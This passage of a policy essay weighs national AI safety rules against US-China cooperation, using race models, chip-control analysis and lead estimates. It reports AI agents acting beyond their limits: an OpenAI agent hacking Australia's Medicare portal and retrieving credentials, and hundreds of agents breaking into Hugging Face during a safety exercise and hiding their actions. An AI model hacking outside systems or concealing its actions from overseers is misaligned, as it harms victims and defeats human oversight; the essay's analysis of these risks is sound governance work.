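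None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation on reporting is only to consider a deadline, and that the government doesn't plan to bring its AI standards to parliament until 2027.

According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's final report calls for independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers' systems, and suggests that laboratories training models abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would probably work with American companies that want Australian customers, but a Chinese laboratory with no business in Australia would have little reason to let the evaluators in. An Australian law that depends on foreign institutes is also itself a form of international cooperation.

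The inquiry also proposed barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to report. That should make companies less afraid of what they might find. Even honest reports need checking, though. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), gave a fuller account, and IT-Online's summary of that account lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

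Australia could also have protected itself better. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an old system, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Stronger defences would work against agents from any country and against human hackers. But an agent that is blocked may just try another target. This one turned to Medicare after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

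The Medicare breach was one of many incidents involving AI agents. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Rules in the developer's country could prevent or shorten many such incidents, but the victim's country can't be sure that those rules exist.

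### Loss of control of a frontier model

National rules against loss of control would need to apply while a company is developing a model, since the danger may appear before release. The British committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training, demand independent proof of safety claims and shut down services whose risks nobody can control. An American regulator with the same powers could make the White House Accord's voluntary commitments compulsory for its signatories. Such a regulator would make an accident in the country's own laboratories less likely, which would benefit other countries too. But its government would still have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect foreigners.

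The example of countries A and B assumes that each laboratory adds its own danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced developer. They model two competing firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research and institutions advance at a steady pace. When the leading firm's technology gets too far ahead of them, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap.

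This gives the leader's own rules a lot of power, but only for a while. For example, if the leader is eight months ahead and stops, while the follower continues at full speed and safety advances half as fast, the follower draws level after eight months. By then, safety has gained four months' worth of progress on the most advanced technology. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the model. If the follower keeps going, the technology starts to pull away from safety again and the leader's pause no longer makes any difference, though the follower might also stop if it is sufficiently afraid of a disaster. The pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the leader's existing model may already be too advanced to control safely.

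Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants the United States to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Unless China adopted a ban too, an American ban would probably delay superintelligence by about the length of the American lead over China. That delay could be very valuable if researchers used it well.

Which model is more accurate depends on whether a less advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe. If it could, every careless laboratory adds to the danger, even one far behind the leaders. If only the most advanced system could, US rules matter far more than any other country's for now, and China's would become just as important if Chinese laboratories caught up.

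Research on keeping AI under control is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to check whether a model is deceiving its developers, it can publish the method and every country can use it. One country's research budget can therefore greatly benefit others. But each laboratory that needs the method still has to apply it, and no country can order a foreign laboratory to do so.

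### Military escalation through error or speed

A government can order its own forces to keep people in charge of important decisions and to test AI systems thoroughly before using them. It can do this without anyone's permission, and its adversaries also benefit, because these rules make a faulty system less likely to start a war by mistake.

But the order binds only one side. If American officers must spend ten minutes confirming a warning of attack while the other side's systems can respond in seconds, they will be under great pressure to skip the confirmation in a crisis. Their caution also can't stop the adversary's system from misreading an American exercise as an attack.

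The problem is probably less severe for nuclear weapons. A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait before retaliating, so it loses little by keeping humans in control even if its rival doesn't. A crew defending a warship against a swarm of drones has much less time to think, and a unilateral rule requiring human control there could get people killed.

The size of the overall risk is hard to estimate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He nevertheless expects fatal mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider.

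Cooperation can provide two things that a national rule can't. One is a limit that both sides expect each other to observe, which the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen barely begins to provide. The other is a quick way to explain an accident, which requires someone on the other side to answer. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

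### The case for relying on national rules

The best argument for national rules is that governments can make and enforce them now. The November chip rule took effect within days, whereas the incident channel between the two countries had not publicly opened by early December. A domestic regulator can enter a laboratory, demand records and impose a fine without first gaining a rival country's trust.

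National rules also reach further than they might seem to. A few companies build the most advanced models, so a single act of Congress could bind all six that signed the White House Accord. A government without its own frontier developers can make good behaviour a condition of access to its market. Even the threat of regulation may help. After the outcry in Australia, Kwon said OpenAI would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. If each country has to collect incident reports at home before it can share them, strict domestic rules would make cooperation easier.

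This is a good argument for passing safety laws without waiting for a treaty, but much weaker evidence that countries already have a substitute for one. The binding rules in both countries mostly serve other purposes, and most of the measures that would reduce these five risks are voluntary, unfinished or only proposed.

The verdicts in the table therefore assume well-designed national rules, rather than the ones now in force.

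| Risk | What national rules can achieve | What they leave | Can they replace cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist misuse | Safeguards on domestic models and stronger defences at home | Poorly guarded or open-weight models from abroad | Partly, until comparable open-weight models appear |
| Theft of model weights | High security at every domestic laboratory | Similar models with weaker security elsewhere | Mostly |
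| Agents acting across borders | Monitoring and prompt reporting by domestic developers, and better-protected websites | Agents from countries without such duties | Partly, and mainly for the developer's own country |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Fewer accidents at home, and extra time if the leading country slows down | Accidents in foreign laboratories, and rivals that catch up | No |
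| Military escalation | Human control and testing in a country's own forces | The other side's errors, and pressure to match its speed | No |

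## Does rivalry push both sides to cut safety?

National safety rules only help if governments are willing to pass them, and rivalry may make governments less willing. If American officials expect Chinese laboratories to rush, they may fear that careful testing would lose them the race, and Chinese officials may think the same about American laboratories. In most formal models of the race, rivalry does create this pressure, but in several of them enough fear of a catastrophe would overcome it. In practice, rivalry has weakened some safety rules and helped to create others. It has promoted testing most for dangers that officials can imagine an enemy exploiting and least for accidents at home.

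### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that rejects the comparison, summarises the usual argument that if we don't build advanced AI, someone worse will. The earlier example of thorough testing was also a prisoner's dilemma, because each government gained by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

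In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to race. If one side is confident that the other will hold back, it prefers to hold back too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides are tempted to cheat, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat if the other is keeping its word, so it may be enough for each to show the other that it is complying.

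### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. Countries A and B each decide whether to race to build a very powerful AI system or to pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. In a catastrophe, both countries get −C instead, so if C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

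Suppose B pauses. A can pause too and get 0.5. If A races instead, it has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing C, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is better for A when C is below about 2.33.

If B races and A pauses, A wins nothing and still has a 15% chance of losing C, so its expected payoff is −0.15C. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and A wins in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is about 0.36 − 0.28C. When B races, then, A does better by racing too if C is below about 2.83.

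B faces the same choice. When C is below 2.33, racing is always better, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Above 2.83, pausing is always better. The table shows what A can expect at three values of C.

| What the countries do | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
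| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A races | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Only B races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

A small increase in A's fear can greatly reduce how much it needs to trust B. When C is 2.4, A should pause only if it thinks there is at least an 85% chance that B will pause. That threshold falls to 63% when C is 2.5 and to 6% when C is 2.8.

The likelihood of a catastrophe matters as much as its size. If each racer's risk were 5% instead of 15%, racing would always be better until C reached 9. At 1%, it would always be better until C reached 49. A government that thought a catastrophe would end civilisation would presumably put C well above 3. If it races anyway, its officials probably think the chance of a catastrophe is much lower than 15%, or haven't thought much about it.

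### Why a lead might make the leader more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to full. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster depends only on how careful the winner was.

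The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team hates to see a rival succeed. At the highest level, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to be careful if being careful means losing.

Suppose there are two such bitter rivals, and differences in ability can matter as much as differences in precautions. The model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own ability or the other's, and an 80% chance if there are five teams in the same position. If the two rivals know each other's abilities, the chance is 67%, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions. Halving the enmity between them lowers the chance to 42%.

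When abilities are public, a wider gap makes the race safer. The leader can take more precautions without losing its lead, and the second team won't take unlimited risks to catch up. This supports the American argument that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. But each team in the model chooses its precautions only once, so a follower can't catch up while the leader is testing.

The finding about information weakens the case for more openness between rivals, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, developers can change speed at any time in response to each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest progress for a while, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. The assumption that each side can respond to the other seems closer to the relationship between Washington and Beijing, which can both change course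 from year to year. Openness is probably more useful and less dangerous when the two sides have something to agree on than when they are only watching each other race.

### Why a lead might make the race more dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments are rational, know what is at stake and care most about survival.

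If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack the project's data centres or chip factories first. A limited attack could start a nuclear war, but Chinese leaders might prefer that risk to permanent subordination. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the project's importance, but the argument for racing assumes that China does understand it. Keeping the project secret would also avoid the danger, though Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible for such a large project. China might also hold back if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose. On this view, a clear American lead is dangerous because it gives China more reason to attack.

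The race would also threaten the winner. A system that could defeat a rival's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be a military disaster too. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very sudden jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, and control is likely to be hardest during such a jump. Even a controllable system would give a few people enormous power, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably undermine American democracy.

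They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, since both governments should prefer joint restraint if each can verify that the other is complying. This conclusion depends on the assumptions they borrow. If AI instead improves armies gradually, a rival can keep up and has less reason to attack. They also think Washington can pursue its broader aim of staying ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a crash programme than against export controls.

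Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They also argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race. This effect could be decisive in a trust dilemma, because a country that announces a race destroys the confidence that would have let both sides stop.

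### When one side pauses and the other races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for unequal countries and for a catastrophe much worse than losing. In its model, a leader and a follower each either race or pause. As in the invented example, C is the harm from a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

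There are four possible outcomes, called strategic worlds. In Preemption, both countries race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, both would rather pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause because racing isn't worth the danger. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

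The table applies the paper's formulas to three sizes of lead. Like the paper's first set of results, it assumes that the winner takes everything and that both sides have a fairly clear idea of what winning requires.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race (Preemption) | Trust decides (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
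|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, no lead | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If C is 5, two equal countries need to trust each other to pause, but if one has a moderate lead, both pause even without trust. If C is 3, two equal countries could agree to pause, but once one has a large lead, the other races regardless. American chip controls aim to widen the gap, so by this reasoning they could secure a joint pause or make one impossible, depending on how frightened Beijing is.

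Under subversion, with the largest lead in the table and C at 2, the follower wins about 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The leader's restraint more than halves the danger, but the remaining risk comes from a country the leader doesn't govern.

A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the loser gets more. If the loser keeps 30% of what a win is worth, two equal countries can sustain a pause once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. This resembles the effect of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A government could therefore make a race less likely by credibly promising to share the benefits of winning, even if nobody changes their mind about the dangers.

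"Pause" is slightly misleading here, because a country that pauses can still win. It is choosing to develop AI more slowly and without risk, an option that may not exist. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave disastrous outcomes at least a 10% chance. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

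### How far the models agree

In two models from RAND, an American research organisation, greater danger can also favour restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and that both see the same benefits and risks. The countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first outweighs the danger. When the danger is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems could create conditions for cooperation.

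Fudenberg and Koh find much the same pattern even when firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. Both firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, they may end up either racing or keeping pace with safety research, and at high risk, only restraint lasts. Patience and faster progress in safety research also favour restraint. But a firm that is behind races until it catches up, much like the follower in Subversion.

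*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger may not stop a race. In its model, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting.

A small change to the invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that once B races, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whether or not A races too. A's restraint then makes no one safer, so A should race however large C is. The disagreement is partly about whether one country's caution reduces the total danger. It probably does if accidents can happen in either country's laboratories. But if officials believe that disaster is coming whatever they do, fearing it more won't make them stop racing.

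### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not behave like the rational players in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, each participant chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, and if the two tied, they shared the prize.

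A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, and Unsafe choices made this more likely. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that they would. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. A caption says this group had the lowest rate of Unsafe choices, but the discussion and the statistical results suggest the opposite.

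The finding in the title came from looking through the data afterwards. Participants tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. In the most detailed analyses, this link was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for each participant's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113).

The opponent's behaviour better predicted what a participant would choose. In the same analyses, among participants in an average position who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But this link also narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis the researchers had planned in advance. The results are consistent with carelessness spreading between rivals, though they don't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

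The experiment is only weak evidence about how governments behave. Its participants risked their own winnings and couldn't harm their opponents, whereas the models of an AI race mostly concern a disaster that hurts both sides. Leaving aside the risk of a setback, participants also earned more when both were unsafe than when both were safe, so they had less reason to want joint restraint. They could see each other's past choices and current progress, which rival governments often can't, and they played for only about ten rounds. A government has advisers, voters and years to reconsider, though generals and companies may also urge it to go faster.

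### Does talk of a race weaken safety rules?

Politicians can also use rivalry as an argument against rules they already dislike. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety oversight because they think speed will make them secure. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

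Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: a lead lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so speed may give only a few months' advantage. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely.

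Abiri's first point is a strong argument against permanently giving up a safeguard for a temporary gain. The strength of his second point depends on the rule. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which is fairly weak evidence of how six months of compulsory testing would affect an AI laboratory. It is also hard to tell how much difference the talk of a race makes. Companies have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and some would probably have found another argument against it if China were not a rival. Abiri acknowledges that similar arguments were made before AI.

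Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a related argument about military AI. Governments haven't agreed on risk thresholds for AI (the levels of danger above which someone has to act), so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards. Khlaaf and Myers West think these groups use the supposed arms race to justify accepting more danger, and use engineering terms such as "safety case" too loosely to guarantee much. If the armed forces adopt unreliable systems as a result, an enemy could exploit the flaws, and the race would leave the country weaker.

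Khlaaf and Myers West's own history includes a case in which rivalry didn't stop a country from setting demanding safety standards. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb, developed formal methods of risk analysis for nuclear technology. He suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths per million people each year. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute the difference between nuclear and AI standards mainly to who sets them: elected representatives and regulators set the nuclear thresholds with advice from experts, whereas AI developers are largely setting their own.

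### When security concerns lead to more testing

Rivalry with China hasn't always affected American safety rules in the same way. Biden tightened the chip controls in the same month that he required developers to report their safety tests. Trump kept competing with China but dropped the requirement. Both presidents wanted to stay ahead, so rivalry alone can't explain the change. They seem to have disagreed about whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead.

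Security concerns have also led the government to continue some testing under Trump, such as the Commerce Department's study of how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. But that testing focuses on misuse and security flaws rather than loss of control.

China has added binding rules on chatbots even while trying to catch up with American developers, though its guidance on loss of control is still voluntary.

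In both countries, officials have been most willing to require or pay for tests when they could see how an enemy, a criminal or a political opponent might exploit a weakness. An accident during training involves no such adversary, and precautions against it are easier to portray as helping the rival country. The White House Accord is a partial exception, but it is voluntary, so it is weak evidence that rivals will accept burdensome precautions against accidents.

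### Can fear bring restraint?

If Roussel and colleagues are right, governments don't need to trust each other to slow down, as long as they are frightened enough. They argue that this is becoming more likely because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. At a safety summit in Britain, 28 countries then signed a declaration about the dangers, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

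Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since moved the other way. Biden's reporting rule ended despite public worry, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational player. But politicians also have elections to win, as they acknowledge, so a president may reasonably fear a recession next year more than a catastrophe in ten years.

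Events in 2026 support their argument better. Washington and Beijing resumed talks because Mythos had alarmed both governments, not because relations had become friendly. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, the leaders of several rival American companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

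But fear can also speed up a race. A model that can break into banks is more dangerous than its predecessors, but that same ability gives governments more reason to want it before a rival has it. In the formal race models, C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so it rises only if a government's fear of catastrophe grows faster than its desire to win. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of existential danger for part of the rush to adopt military AI. After Mythos, Washington both reopened talks with Beijing and ordered Anthropic to keep its best models from foreigners.

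Fear of a catastrophe also does more to prevent a race when both governments share it. Suppose A puts C at 2.5 in the invented example, while B thinks a catastrophe would be much less serious and puts it at 1. B will race whatever A does. A would prefer a joint pause, but since B won't pause, A's best choice is to race too. Something like this may have happened in Geneva in 2024, when the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. If A puts C at 4, it will pause even while B races, but it will have to accept whatever B builds.

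## Can a technological lead or a threat replace an agreement?

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously doubt that the United States needs an agreement with China to reduce them. One argument is that chip controls keep American developers ahead, giving them extra time to make their systems safe. Another is that neither country will try to build an overwhelmingly powerful system if the other threatens to sabotage it. A lead could perhaps replace an agreement for about a year, if the leader spent that year on safety. A threat of sabotage might discourage an open bid for dominance, but it would do little to prevent accidents.

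### The case for a lead

In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is not to squander the large advantage in computing power they already have. It wanted Washington to close loopholes in the chip controls and deter distillation. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the company thought the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington acted quickly. That lead would give democracies time to set norms for AI and more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts.

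Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and explained how he would use the extra time. He had come to support slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

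Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. He doesn't think a pause in 2023 would have achieved much, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers couldn't have learned much about those problems from them. On this view, a lead is most useful if the leader saves it until its models are capable enough to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

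An Anthropic co-founder has proposed three steps to pace AI development. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he accepts that the size of the American lead therefore limits how far democracies can slow down.

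Amodei therefore sees the lead as a way to begin slowing down before a deal with China, but he still wants the deal. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* describes his third step as coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Others ask whether the United States could slow down without China's help. mtslive's *America First* points out that a slowdown requires that help only if China might otherwise overtake the United States, and claims that just one country can currently produce a frontier model.

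The present American lead looks too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. He wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China continued at full speed, that lead would allow at most one year of his "extra year or two". A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but that is Anthropic's hope for 2028.

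### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

The argument fails if the leader uses its lead only to get further ahead. Anthropic has given up a little of its own lead. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that he called this six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

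The United States may be nine months ahead of China, but no American company can spend nine months on safety without losing its place to another. A law could solve this by slowing them all at once. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

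The United States has a lead in AI, but its government has no plan to use that lead to slow down. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the White House Accord is voluntary.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch, an American research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that estimate because Epoch counts from the day a model becomes public. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

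The gap would be larger if Chinese developers couldn't use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation reduces that lead by about half, or 6.5 months, though it has little evidence for this estimate.

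ChinaTalk calls the wider phenomenon "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A laboratory a few months behind can copy methods that have already worked, buy older training data cheaply, or steal secrets. On these figures, China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

American companies are trying to make their models harder to distill. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut what distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It also expects attackers to find ways around these measures, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning helps least in programming, because the customer still sees each action the model takes and can test whether the code works. This limitation matters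 because China seems closest to the United States in programming, which is also the skill most useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI.

These estimates also show roughly how far open-weight models lag behind closed American ones, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. They suggest that safeguards on closed American models keep new abilities from most criminals for about seven months.

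### Do chip controls lengthen the gap?

Supporters of the controls think computing power explains most of the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic to a Senate committee, called advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor Washington could control in the race. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

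Anthropic's May paper cites a projection that chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Huawei's total could still grow while that percentage falls. If Nvidia's total tripled in that time, Huawei's would increase by half.

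Opponents of the controls say the restrictions push Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers, which can then afford to make better chips. Howard Lutnick followed this reasoning in hoping to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. But China ordered few H200s even after Washington allowed the sales. The controls may have helped create China's desire for its own chips, but relaxing them hasn't removed it.

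The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that 16 times as much computing power is worth a lead of 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly three months. If the controls spurred Chinese chipmakers so much that China's laboratories doubled their computing power relative to America's, the United States would lose about three months of its lead. The controls probably lengthen the lead for the next year or two, because Chinese factories can't quickly replace what the controls keep out, but nobody has good evidence about their effect over ten years.

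### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, an American slowdown would also slow China. ChinaTalk considers two versions of such a slowdown. In one, the government limits how much computing power companies use, or how much of their research they let AI do. The United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. By the arithmetic above, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months.

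In the other version, laboratories keep building but test each model for longer before releasing it. If they held every model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to distil it, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. ChinaTalk concludes that, without an agreement, the United States could regulate more than many people think.

That is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would hand the lead to China. But a delayed release only prevents harm that begins after release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that got into Medicare's files. Rivals can also copy by means other than distillation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that AI's key ideas would leak, because Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its strict security. Ord expects rival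 teams to stay so close behind that a developer who left safety work until the end would have very little time for it.

### How long could a leader stop?

In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how much time a technological lead provides. His numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of the United States and China, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

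The model starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from start to end in 18 months. Running a capable AI system and training a stronger one are both dangerous, but safety research lowers both dangers for every later system. If the leader were alone and never slowed down, it would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a follower racing behind it, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80%.

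The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the leader stops, the follower catches up quickly at first and then more slowly, because less is left to copy.

A simple version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows where the main numbers come from. Let *a* be the speed of that research, *G* the gap when the leader stops, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops is *u* = *δG*/*a*, and the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, it was *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + *u*) ln(1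 + *u*)/*u*.

Gan assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, so this expression has to equal 2. *u* must then be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's initial progress. In this version, the follower closes about 41% of the gap in the first three months after the leader stops, but only about 12% in the last three. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion's initial share is 81%.

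The 81% therefore depends on two assumptions, the lag and the catch-up time. If the catch-up time were still 12 months, the simple version would give 58% for a lag of eight months and 94% for a lag of four. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be twice as far behind without drafting also points to heavy dependence on American work, though it measures something slightly different.

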